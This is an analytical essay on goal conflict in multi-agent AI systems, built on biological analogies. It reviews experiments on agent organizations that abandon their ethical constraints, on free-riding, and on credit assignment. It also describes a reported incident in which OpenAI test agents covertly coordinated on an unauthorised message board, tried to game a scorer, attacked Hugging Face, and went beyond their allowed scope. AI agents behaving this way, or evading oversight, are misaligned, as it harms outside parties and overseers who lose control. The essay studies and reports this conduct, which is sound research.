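Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to organizations of agents running on the same model. Ten were consultancy jobs based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a bank wants 25% more profit from its lending, and its data show that it earns most from poorer and minority customers who keep extending their loans. The other two were software jobs: the sepsis policy and a news recommender for which false articles tend to attract more views.

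Each task had a business score and what the researchers call an ethics score. In the software jobs, the ethics score reflected sepsis cases the software missed or misinformation it recommended. In the consultancy jobs, a language model graded each proposal from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The single agent received a list of the organization's roles and was told to simulate a discussion among them, so that role-playing alone would not explain a difference between its results and the organization's.

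With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. In the consultancy jobs, single agents led on ethics by 2.92 points. They refused more often, and refusals earned perfect ethics scores, but the lead was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters who judged 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them also scored organizations lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters were crowdworkers, and their scores correlated only moderately with the automated grader's (0.57), but both rated organizations lower.

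In response to the bank's request, for example, one agent working alone refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed fairer loans. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. One organization proposed concentrating on areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

The gap in ethics scores between single agents and organizations depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps of similar size. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the 0-to-1 scale in the consultancy jobs, and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis job. In the news job, single agents and organizations both improved by about 0.21, so the gap of 0.142 remained. Shen and colleagues report that in the software jobs, ethics scores with Opus 4.5 still fell as the number of agents rose from one to eight,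 so the sepsis gap may not be this small at every team size.

The gap was mostly absent in the two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in an organization. GPT-5-mini worked badly in organizations because its agents often failed to send emails or to format them correctly. When the researchers graded the OpenAI models against principles from OpenAI's published specification, they found differences in only some scenarios. An organization can therefore behave worse than a single agent running the same model, but this does not always happen.

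### How the organizations dropped their constraints

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Managers divided each job into narrow subtasks, and anything they left out of a subtask's description tended to disappear from the work. Agents that worked on financial projections or searched the web contributed to harmful proposals without considering the ethics, while agents with broader roles raised concerns. Agents working alone saw the whole problem and always discussed the ethics. In the news job, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards against misinformation, while 37 of 50 organizations used a language model without such safeguards.

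Objections often had no effect. In the consultancy, agents busy with their subtasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then left the objectors out of later emails, so the agent that wrote the final proposal was less likely to hear from anyone who had refused to take part. Other agents added warnings to an unethical plan instead of rejecting it. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' training to be helpful.

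Reviewers were too deferential. In one run of the news job, an agent devised an evaluation strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the strategy without mentioning that the two were inconsistent. More generally, reviewers ran the existing tests but did not check whether the new code conflicted with their own. Having a reviewer may make agents less careful, if each assumes that another will catch any problems.

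This was mainly coordination failure, because no agent gained by harming the organization. The agents all worked on one product and had no budgets or rewards of their own, so they had no separate gain to tie to the organization's. The organization did not lose by its own business measure either. The bank's borrowers and the readers of false news would have lost. Each run began from prompts set by the researchers, so no later agent inherited a habit of ignoring objections.

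The treatment of objectors comes closest to conflict between levels. An agent trying to stop a proposal and one trying to finish it cannot both succeed, so their goals conflict. But unlike a honeybee worker that lays eggs, the agents who cut off the objectors were doing the work their organization needed.

Shen and colleagues also created goal conflicts deliberately. They sampled 90 consultancies with different structures and sizes, and told a proportion of the agents in some of them to ignore ethics. In every organization that no other beat on both business and ethics scores, either all the agents had this instruction or none did. Mixed organizations did worse, and a few agents with the instruction lowered the ethics score without a proportionate improvement in business. This fits the idea that opposed goals waste effort, though the researchers had written the opposition into the prompts.

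### A trained agent that stops contributing

Free-riding looks more like conflict, because a free rider leaves the work to others and still shares in the result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied what seems to be a clear case. Two agents took turns on mathematics problems, one planning and monitoring the work and the other carrying out the steps. Training rewarded the pair only for the final answer. As training went on, the second agent often produced blank replies or copied the planner's text.

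To measure this, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one step and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. If blocking an agent's reply barely changed the predictions, the reply had contributed little. Both agents contributed substantially before training, but afterwards nearly all the contribution came from the planner. The pair's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised it to 75.6, and the researchers' full set of changes to the training raised it to 78.4.

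However, the agent that stopped working gained nothing by it. The two agents were the same model with different prompts, so they shared their weights as well as their reward, and neither was rewarded separately for saving effort. Tying the agent's gain to the team's success could not have prevented the behaviour, because the reward already depended on the team's success when it appeared.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness partly to the training method, which divides the credit for an attempt by the number of turns it took. If one attempt succeeds in two turns and another in four, each turn gets half the credit in the first and a quarter in the second. Other things being equal, training then strengthens whatever led to the shorter attempt, and blank or copied replies shorten attempts. This explanation is weaker for failed attempts, where the same division should make the penalty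 per turn heavier for the shorter attempt, although they claim the opposite. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it, so it must have had other causes too.

Training made the behaviour more common because it assigned credit badly, not because it made more copies of either agent. The two agents had no conflicting interests in the result.

### Free-riding in public-goods games

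In a public-goods game, free-riding does pay. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and its members divided it equally. An agent that contributed *c* tokens to a pool with *N* members and total contributions *C* ended up with

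20 − *c* + 1.6*C*/*N*

If all seven agents join one pool, a contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 of a token, to the agent that gave it, so the contributor loses even though the group gains. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends with 32 tokens. If one keeps its 20 while the others contribute theirs, it ends with about 47 and the others with about 27.

Each round, agents could also choose to join either a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another or a group without this option. The prompts explained the rules but did not tell the agents what to aim for. The researchers counted an agent as free-riding in a round when it contributed five tokens or fewer.

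OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, free-rode 69% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B and three other models without such training never did. Results for other reasoning models were mixed, although the title suggests that reasoning causes free-riding. o3-mini free-rode 7%, 0% and 30% of the time at its low, medium and high reasoning settings, and o1-preview did so 51% of the time. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting each came from a single run. The tests took place in early 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced all of these.

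Some of o1-mini's explanations included the explicit statement that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. This is a goal conflict, because the agent gained tokens by making the group worse off. The researchers varied the game's main parameters for o1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B and found largely the same patterns, but they did not report a version in which an agent's payoff was the same as the group's. No agent inherited anything from another, so the conflict was not evolutionary.

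The players were also less of an organization than a consultancy is, because they had no shared task apart from the pool and could not talk to each other. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a game closer to an organization, with managers, elections, and punishments that can vary in how visible they are to the group. Researchers can use it to study agents that compete for power within a group, where holding a position can itself be a gain.

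### Changing an agent's share of the benefit

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested directly whether selfish behaviour stops when an agent's gain depends more on the whole. Each of two agents chose among several options, one of which was unsafe. Neither could tell which of its own options was unsafe, but each could find out which of the other's was and post a warning. An agent that did so lost the chance to earn a reward for a task of its own.

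In the main test, a script played the partner and always did its part, so the team succeeded exactly when the tested agent helped. Doing its own task earned the agent 0.35. Looking up the partner's unsafe option cost *k*. Team success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share *α* of it. By helping rather than working for itself, the agent therefore gained

*α* − 0.35 − *k*

At *k* = 0.10, the agent gained from helping only if its share was above 0.45. The team gained at any share, because a benefit of 1 exceeded the total loss of 0.45. By changing *α* alone, Malenfant could change how much the agent's gain depended on the team's without changing what helping was worth to the team.

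Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine values of *k*. The table shows how often three of the models helped when helping lost them 0.05, made no difference to them, or gained them 0.05.

| Model | Helping loses 0.05 | No difference | Helping gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0% | 3% | Nearly 100% |

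GPT-5.6 Sol gives the clearest example of a goal conflict in these experiments. It did not warn its partner when staying silent gave it a slightly higher payoff, and it always helped once its share of the team's success made helping worthwhile. The experimenter assigned the private payoff, so the result shows that the model responds to such incentives, but not that it would bring a selfish goal of its own to an organization.

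Other models often helped at a loss. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping reduced its reward, and Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Opus 4.8 helped in only 15% of decisions just below the break-even point, so it must have helped more often where its loss was greater. A simple calculation of its own payoff cannot explain this pattern. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and some of their written explanations mentioned the loss and prioritized protecting the partner from the unsafe option.

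Results from one game may not carry over to another. When both agents were language models, Fable 5 looked up the partner's unsafe option in 56% of episodes if the lookup was free, and in 6% if it carried a penalty of 0.15. So a model that almost always helped a scripted partner rarely helped in the full game. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) cautions that models that free-ride in games may do the same in real systems with several agents. That is a reason to test the real system, and Fable 5's results suggest that a single game would be a poor substitute.

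Malenfant also found a case that only looks like free-riding. An automatic method rewrote the prompt for Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, over several rounds to raise the team's overall score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while lookups fell from 51.1% of opportunities to 0.3%. The agents had almost stopped paying for each other's information. But the unsafe option in these tasks was always the one with the highest visible value, so the new prompt let each agent avoid it without help. Without this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-value option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. The agents' habit of not helping had carried over from one prompt to the next because it raised the whole team's score. This made the prompt unreliable, but it didn't put the agents in conflict with the team.

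### When users copy the agents that earn more

In these experiments, free-riding never spread through free riders leaving more copies than other agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added copying in a simulation in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games, including a public-goods game. They requested a selfish strategy in half of the prompts and a collective one in the other half. The models then turned their strategies into code, so hundreds of agents could play without calling a language model for every move.

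In the simulation, 512 users each chose a model and an attitude, selfish or collective. Their agents played in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64. After each round of games, a user compared results with another randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. With groups of 64, the population moved towards mostly selfish agents and low total payoffs.

The rules of the public-goods game show why group size matters. An agent gives up 1 to contribute, and the whole group shares the 2 that this produces. The contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Random groups of 64 also differ less in their proportion of contributors than random groups of 4 do, so a selfish agent in a large group loses very little from its own effect on the others.

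The answer to all three questions is yes here. A selfish agent gains while its group loses, its advantage would disappear if everyone received the group's average, and its attitude spreads because it earns more. The simulation thus contains an evolutionary conflict, although Willis and colleagues built in its main ingredients by asking for selfish strategies and having users copy whatever earned the most. They describe the work as showing where such pressures lead, not as a forecast. The agents also acted for separate users, so the closest real case would be many assistants that share a limited service, not the subagents of one firm. A firm could create similar conditions by reusing the prompts of the agents that score highest individually.

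### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how they came to do it. For the investigation, two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI.

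OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some found a way to communicate, and over about five days roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Nearly all the agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, because some targets in the test had no usable weakness of the specified kind. They used the board to look for a general way to get a passing score anyway, and the attack grew out of this effort. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked and were less motivated by stealing answers.

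The agents divided the work among themselves. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and others delegated parts of what they received. The agents developed conventions for claiming work or telling others to stop, though these sometimes broke down into disputes. The group therefore fits Shen and colleagues' definition of an AI organization. But it had formed inside OpenAI's test without OpenAI's approval, so an account of who was in conflict with whom has to cover three levels: the single agent, the board and OpenAI.

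METR describes remarkably little free-riding by individual agents at the board's expense. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Those agents often had less to lose, and some believed they could no longer pass. Even so, the volunteers behaved more like workers that give up reproduction than like workers that lay eggs. The comparison can't be taken further, because METR did not measure whether volunteering affected how many later agents resembled the volunteers.

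The conflict was between the board, whose agents were trying to get passing scores, and OpenAI, which wanted a valid test that stayed within its limits. METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought the research would be broadly useful to the board and were inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

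Similarly, in the fruit fly, *Segregation Distorter* and its helper genes work together at the expense of the rest of the genome. Cooperation among some parts can worsen a conflict with the larger collective, so someone who looked only at how well the agents worked together could have mistaken the message board for a success.

It is harder to say whether the behaviour would have stopped if the agents' gain had depended on what OpenAI wanted. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which suggests that the scoring contributed. If an honest report that a task was impossible had earned a pass, those agents would have had less reason to cheat. But an agent that joined in mainly to help its peers might have done so anyway. The agents also misunderstood the scoring. They put a great deal of effort into evading a check that OpenAI had not implemented, so changing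 the reward would have helped only if they knew about the change.

The evidence is weakest on inheritance. During the incident, agents copied methods posted on the board, and newcomers adopted them quickly, but this does not show that the agents or their models left more successors as a result. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. One OpenAI researcher told METR's team that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their readiness to accept assignments. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI has since deactivated the research model. On present evidence, the incident was a goal conflict between a group of agents and the organization that ran them, and it is unknown whether selection played any part.

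METR also used AI agents for much of its analysis, because the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available. It found errors in the agents' work and expects that others remain. It warns that these agents may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The scale of the communication is better established than the accounts of individual agents' motives.

### Kulveit's theory of agents made of agents

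Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term "vertical conflict" for a conflict between an agent and a larger agent that it is part of. A horizontal conflict is between agents at the same level, such as two coding agents with opposed targets. The incident at OpenAI involved both kinds. Agents on the board sometimes got in each other's way, while the board as a whole worked against OpenAI.

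Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of such arrangements, which he calls hierarchical agency. Game theory describes horizontal conflict well, but it usually puts all the players on one level. It can describe a firm as one player or its employees as many, but has no standard way to describe the firm as an agent made up of its employees. Kulveit compares this to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers knew a lot about strategy but had no common mathematics for it.

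He wants a theory that represents the whole and its parts by the same kind of mathematical object. It should allow them to hold different beliefs, since a company may act on beliefs about the market that few of its employees share. It should also allow each level to have goals about the other, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Evolutionary theory partly does this, because the Price equation treats both agents and teams as units that leave copies. But the equation does not describe their goals, and most of the conflicts found so far in AI organizations concern goals.

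A small model proposed in response to Kulveit shows what such a theory might look like. In this model, an agent counts as having a goal only if some set of beliefs and preferences would make its decision the single best one. By this test, the parts of a system can qualify as agents when the whole does not. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails by tossing a coin. Each player can count as having a goal if each believes that the other would anticipate and exploit a fixed choice, but the pair cannot, because a random mixture of results is never better than the best single result in the mixture.

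One objection is that the components of AI systems are not usefully seen as agents. A subagent that searches the web and reports what it finds may have no more of a purpose than a search engine, and saying that it conflicts with the organization would then only obscure a bad instruction. Kulveit's criterion offers an answer, which is to treat a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps to predict what it will do, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed. Kulveit is interested in systems where this holds for at least two levels at once, and admits that he has no satisfactory account of what turns a collection of agents into a larger agent.

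By this criterion, the objection holds for the consultancy's narrow specialists but not for the message board. An observer can predict the specialists' behaviour about as well from the subtask the manager wrote as from any theory of what they want. The board's members kept trying to understand the scorer better through several changes of method, and hundreds of them switched to a new approach within hours when it looked more promising. An observer who treated the board as an agent with that aim would have predicted the switch better than one who read only the instructions OpenAI had given each agent.

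## Suppressing conflict in AI organizations

People who run a group of AI agents can reward them as a team, let them penalise or review one another, control what is copied from one job to the next, or try to train them to keep to a common aim without a controller. Each method resembles a mechanism that limits conflict in genomes, bodies or insect colonies. Shared rewards and sanctions mainly address goal conflicts, while control over copying addresses evolutionary conflicts. Researchers have tested shared rewards and sanctions in small experiments, but the case for controlling copying or doing without a controller rests mostly on argument.

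### Rewarding the team

During training, a shared reward suppresses conflict much as fair meiosis does in a genome. Every agent receives the team's score, so no agent can raise its own score without raising everyone's.

AI organizations have an advantage over human firms in suppressing conflict. When ten partners split a profit equally, each keeps a tenth of whatever their own effort adds. If some extra effort would add 1 to the profit, but a partner would need more than 0.2 in return to make it worthwhile, the partner's share of 0.1 is too small and they do better by slacking. A training score doesn't have to be divided, so all ten agents can receive the full 1, which is enough to make the extra effort worthwhile.

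The drawback is that a single score doesn't show which agents earned it. Suppose each of *n* agents has an even chance of doing its part, independently of the others, and the score is the number of parts done. Each agent then accounts for 1/*n* of the variance in the score, or 4% in a team of 25. Training will often strengthen the behaviour of an agent that did nothing in a successful team, and weaken that of one that worked well in a failed team. These errors average out over enough attempts, but larger teams need more attempts.

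Researchers call the problem of working out how much each agent contributed "credit assignment". Zhang and colleagues, who studied the lazy agent described earlier, note that agents that rely on others have been a persistent problem in both older multi-agent systems and those built on language models. Many training methods still give every agent only the team's reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, points out that one prominent method of this kind does not directly address free-riding.

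### Working out who contributed

One remedy is to compare what the team achieved with what it would have achieved without a given agent. If the team's score is *R*, and its score without agent *i* is *R*₋ᵢ, the agent's credit is

*D*ᵢ = *R* − *R*₋ᵢ

The agent's actions cannot change *R*₋ᵢ, because the agent is absent from that version of the team. Anything it does to raise its credit therefore still raises the team's score by the same amount, but its teammates' luck no longer obscures its own contribution. In the team of 25, each agent's credit would depend only on whether it did its own part.

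*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tests this idea on pairs of agents, in which one thinks about a mathematics problem and the other solves it. Explicit credit often improved the pair's results, especially on MATH500, but the gains varied across models and sets of problems. In a second method, agents rate themselves and each other, but most of the reward still depends on whether the final answer is correct.

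Removing one agent at a time can mislead when agents' work overlaps. The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with overlap by averaging what each agent adds to the team over all the orders in which the agents could join. The table compares the two kinds of credit for agents A and B on a job worth 1.

| Who can do the job | Credit by removal (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Only both together | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
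| Either one alone | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A alone, but not B | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The middle row could describe two agents that check the same program for the same fault. Removing just one of them doesn't change the team's result, so neither gets credit, and training does not reinforce the checking in either. The Shapley value avoids this problem but requires a score for every subset of the team, 1,024 subsets for ten agents and over a million for twenty. Researchers can estimate it from a sample of subsets, but according to the orchestration survey, even that is intractable for teams of the size that industry uses.

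The Shapley value can also bring back competition within the team. Suppose A and B are both needed at first, and then A learns to do B's part too. The job moves from the top row to the bottom one, and A's credit doubles even though the team achieves no more than before. Credit by removal would give A nothing extra.

Tests of credit for individual agents have been small so far. *COSAC* (2026) trained four small language models to answer ten science questions in turn, with each model seeing the earlier answers. When the reward required the models to agree on the correct answer, the final team reward was 0.91 with individual credit and 0.84 with a group baseline. At the other extreme of the reward settings tested, the group baseline had the higher final average, but the error bars overlapped.

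Other methods are designed for larger organizations. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), another survey, describes one for a main agent with several subagents. This method compares teams with different members to estimate what each agent contributes, then compares each agent's own attempts with one another. In another method, a language model reads the whole conversation and judges every agent's contribution. An agent might earn credit from such a judge by making its work sound important. It would then gain without helping the team, which a shared reward is supposed to prevent.

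### Evolving what agents find rewarding

Earlier work went further and let selection shape the rewards themselves. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang et al., 2018), each agent used two neural networks. A policy network chose the agent's actions, and a reward network turned what happened into the reward that trained the policy network. Agents in the same game had separate policy networks but shared a reward network.

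Policy networks and reward networks evolved separately. A policy network's fitness was the reward its own agent earned, while a reward network's fitness was the group's total return. A reward network that gave agents a bonus for taking resources from each other might produce policies that were very good at taking them, but the reward network would leave fewer copies if groups using it earned less overall. The nearest biological counterpart is selection among insect colonies, which can change how workers respond to a signal while individual workers still compete.

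The method was an alternative to assortative matchmaking, which groups similar agents together and so has much the same effect as raising relatedness. The method would be harder to use on a present-day AI organization, because most operators start with a finished language model and can change its prompt much more easily than the rewards that trained it.

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) mainly discuss how AI systems could keep generating new data to learn from, and they suggest that major transitions offer one model. In their account, a collective aligns its parts from above by controlling what they experience. For instance, each agent in a group may lose by cooperating alone, even though all would gain if everyone cooperated. A higher-level unit could give the agents a single choice between everyone cooperating and no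 one cooperating. In an AI organization, a manager might ask every subagent to release its spare computing time on the condition that all the others do too.

This kind of control can leave some competition in place. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that developing mammals produce too many cells and keep those that form suitable connections with others. They also cite machine-learning studies in which a higher-level process aligned the incentives of selfish learners. But they acknowledge that cooperation arranged by hand tends to be brittle and to carry over poorly to new situations.

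They also point out that more intelligent parts may be more useful, but simpler parts are easier to control, and that parts have repeatedly become simpler during major transitions. Mitochondria came to depend on genes in the nucleus, and some specialised insect castes have smaller brains. An operator can simplify subagents by giving them narrow jobs. In Shen and colleagues' consultancies, however, the agents that voiced ethical concerns were the ones with broader roles. Simplifying a subagent may therefore remove its ability to notice a bad plan as well as its ability to pursue a separate goal.

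### Sanctions among agents

Honeybee workers police one another by eating the eggs other workers lay, and some experiments let AI agents police free riders by punishing them. In the public-goods games run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents in the group with sanctions could spend tokens to reward or punish each other, and they kept any tokens they didn't spend. Everyone gains when punishment makes a free rider contribute, but only the punisher spends tokens on it, so each agent does best if another agent does the punishing. The researchers call this a second-order dilemma.

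In Frank's model, selection can favour policing even when it lowers the fitness of the individual that polices, but subagents that leave no copies would need some other reason to police, such as an instruction or a habit from training. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that models without special training in reasoning contributed 69–94% in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' games, while reasoning models contributed 27–63%. The option to punish evidently did not raise the reasoning models' contributions to the level of the others.

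Agents may also punish members that cooperate. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language models with people in a four-player public-goods game. Each token put in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6. When people could punish one another, they contributed about twelve tokens more in the final round. Simulations with language models did not follow this pattern, and agents that contributed more tended to be punished more.

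People in some societies also punish high contributors, sometimes in retaliation for earlier punishment. Retaliation does not seem to explain why the agents did so. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was close to zero for models of every size (−0.13 to +0.12). Honeybee policing works because workers mostly spare the queen's eggs. If agents cannot target punishment as accurately, giving them the power to punish could discourage the members that contribute most to the group.

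An operator can avoid the second-order dilemma by having a separate program impose the penalties. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability* describes such a system, which other researchers designed to prevent collusion among agents in a market. One component monitors market signals according to fixed rules and another raises the penalties step by step, so no trading agent has to give up anything to punish another. However, fixed rules detect only the offences their designers thought to measure.

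### Why a reviewer may not police

Many AI organizations have one agent review another's work, but review is often a poor substitute for policing. A honeybee worker can remove another worker's egg without anyone's approval, and doing so helps spread her own genes. By contrast, the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' software teams tended to defer to the agent that wrote the code.

A reviewer with the same narrow task as the author is likely to miss the same faults. If two reviewers each miss one fault in five and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one fault in 25. But if a manager leaves a safety requirement out of the task description that everyone receives, neither reviewer knows to look for it, and adding more reviewers with the same description would not help.

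The way the organization rewards its reviewer can make this worse. If the whole team earns its reward by finishing, a reviewer whose objection delays the work loses as much as anyone else. Rewarding the reviewer for each fault it finds removes its incentive to check once faults become rare enough. For example, if one program in 50 has a fault, and the reviewer gains 1 for each fault found but loses 0.05 for each check, it loses 0.03 per check on average and does better by approving everything. The operator could plant known faults to test whether the reviewer is checking, although an agent might learn to recognise them.

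Suppressor genes are a model for a better arrangement because they benefit from different outcomes than the chromosome they restrain. By analogy, a reviewer should know the organization's full target, be penalized when the organization misses it, and be able to stop the work. An experiment could test this by varying only the reviewer's instructions and reward.

### The dispute over breeding and self-spreading AI

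An operator can protect later jobs by starting every job from a saved template that running agents cannot edit. A subagent may still do damage during one job, but any behavior it picked up does not carry over to the next. The early separation of germ cells protects later generations in a similar way. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have disagreed about whether people can keep this kind of control over AI in general.

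Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* in 2023. In a set of slides, Hendrycks (2024) sets out the paper's argument that evolution by natural selection produces selfish behaviour, that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies that erode human control. He expects this selection to come largely from competition, which leads people to copy some systems more than others.

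Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply in *The Selfish Machine* that the result depends on who does the selecting. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less typically Darwinian, and argue that it becomes less so as intelligent planners direct more of it. Even in a ruthless market, people can select AI systems for obedience, just as farmers have bred animals to be docile. But Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

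*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, 2026) argues that selfish replication in open "ecosystem" scenarios reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. It therefore recommends that people control AI replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection pressures to work against deception.

Müller and colleagues also argue that domesticated animals are a poor guide to AI. People bred animals for traits such as fur colour and milk, which hardly affected how easy the animals were to control. People will probably select AI for greater cognitive capacity, but their own advantage in that capacity is what lets them stay in control. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have bred ever stronger chess programs without losing control of them. The example shows that a system can become more capable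 without acquiring a drive to dominate. But chess programs can't write code and run it on other computers, so the example doesn't show that systems with those abilities would stay easy to control.

Müller and colleagues and Boudry also disagree about selection by many people. Anyone can modify and copy a model whose weights are public, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares the people doing this to the many farmers and dog owners who shaped crops and breeds without a central plan. He adds that an AI system that criminals have bred for hacking still serves human purposes, even if they are harmful. The disagreement matters for deciding whether AI has gone wild, but it matters less to an organization affected by the result, because a trait can harm the organization whether or not people chose it.

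Boudry published a shorter version of his case as a commentary in PNAS. Müller and colleagues argued in a July 2026 reply that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously in one run out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 test runs will show no failure. In a million runs, the same system would be expected to fail about 1,000 times. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that selecting systems by their behaviour carries some risk but notes that people bred dogs by their visible traits for millennia. However, dog breeders did not release millions of copies of one animal at once.

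The two sides also disagree about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but say that it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. They also invoke the precautionary principle, which Boudry thinks gives too little weight to the benefits people lose by holding a technology back, as with opposition to nuclear power. He denies that the deceptive behaviour of today's models serves any selfish goal, because deceiving people does not affect a deployed model's future copying.

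That last argument does not always hold for AI organizations that reuse prompts. If an operator keeps the prompts of agents that report success, an agent's prompt may be copied because the agent deceived the operator. Operators could then use their records to apply Boudry's own test for evolved deception, which is whether deceptive variants outcompete honest ones over many generations because of an inherited difference.

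The disagreement over policy is smaller than the papers' titles suggest. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that imperfect attempts to remove such agents would favour those best at evading removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long arms race between the agents and defenders, like the one over computer viruses, rather than a permanent victory for either side.

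### When people select for the wrong trait

A recent experiment shows that selection can go wrong without any agent escaping control. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes markets of 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, the agents received the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for submitting any answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged agents 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they produced.

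Agents started with 1,000 units. When one went bankrupt, the researchers removed it, chose a parent from the five most profitable survivors, and had a language model write a variation of the parent's prompt for a new agent. The agents never learned the payment rule or received feedback. In a neutral condition without payments, the researchers removed two random agents each round and chose parents at random. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

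| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

The token market selected against accuracy indirectly, by charging for tokens. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and were right more often, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. One evolved prompt described its agent as "a silent calculator". Accuracy rose in the neutral condition, though the rise was not statistically significant. This suggests that any bias from rewriting the prompts was towards longer and more accurate answers, but selection in the token market was strong enough to overcome it.

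The experimenters wrote the rules, so Boudry could reasonably call this domestication. The experiment supports Müller and colleagues' claim that breeding can go wrong, but not the claim that AI is close to evolving in the wild. The agents did not form teams or interact directly, so there was no conflict between levels. The result is still relevant to anyone who reuses the prompts of the subagents that cost least to run, because safety checks use tokens and this selection could gradually remove them.

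### Setting limits on copying

Rana and Singh argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeding and open evolution until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing five properties of a system: whether it can start new instances, whether prompts, memories or code persist, how these can change, what favours some variants over others, and which outside tools and services it can reach. They give the example of Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, subagents, skills and memory during one continuous run.

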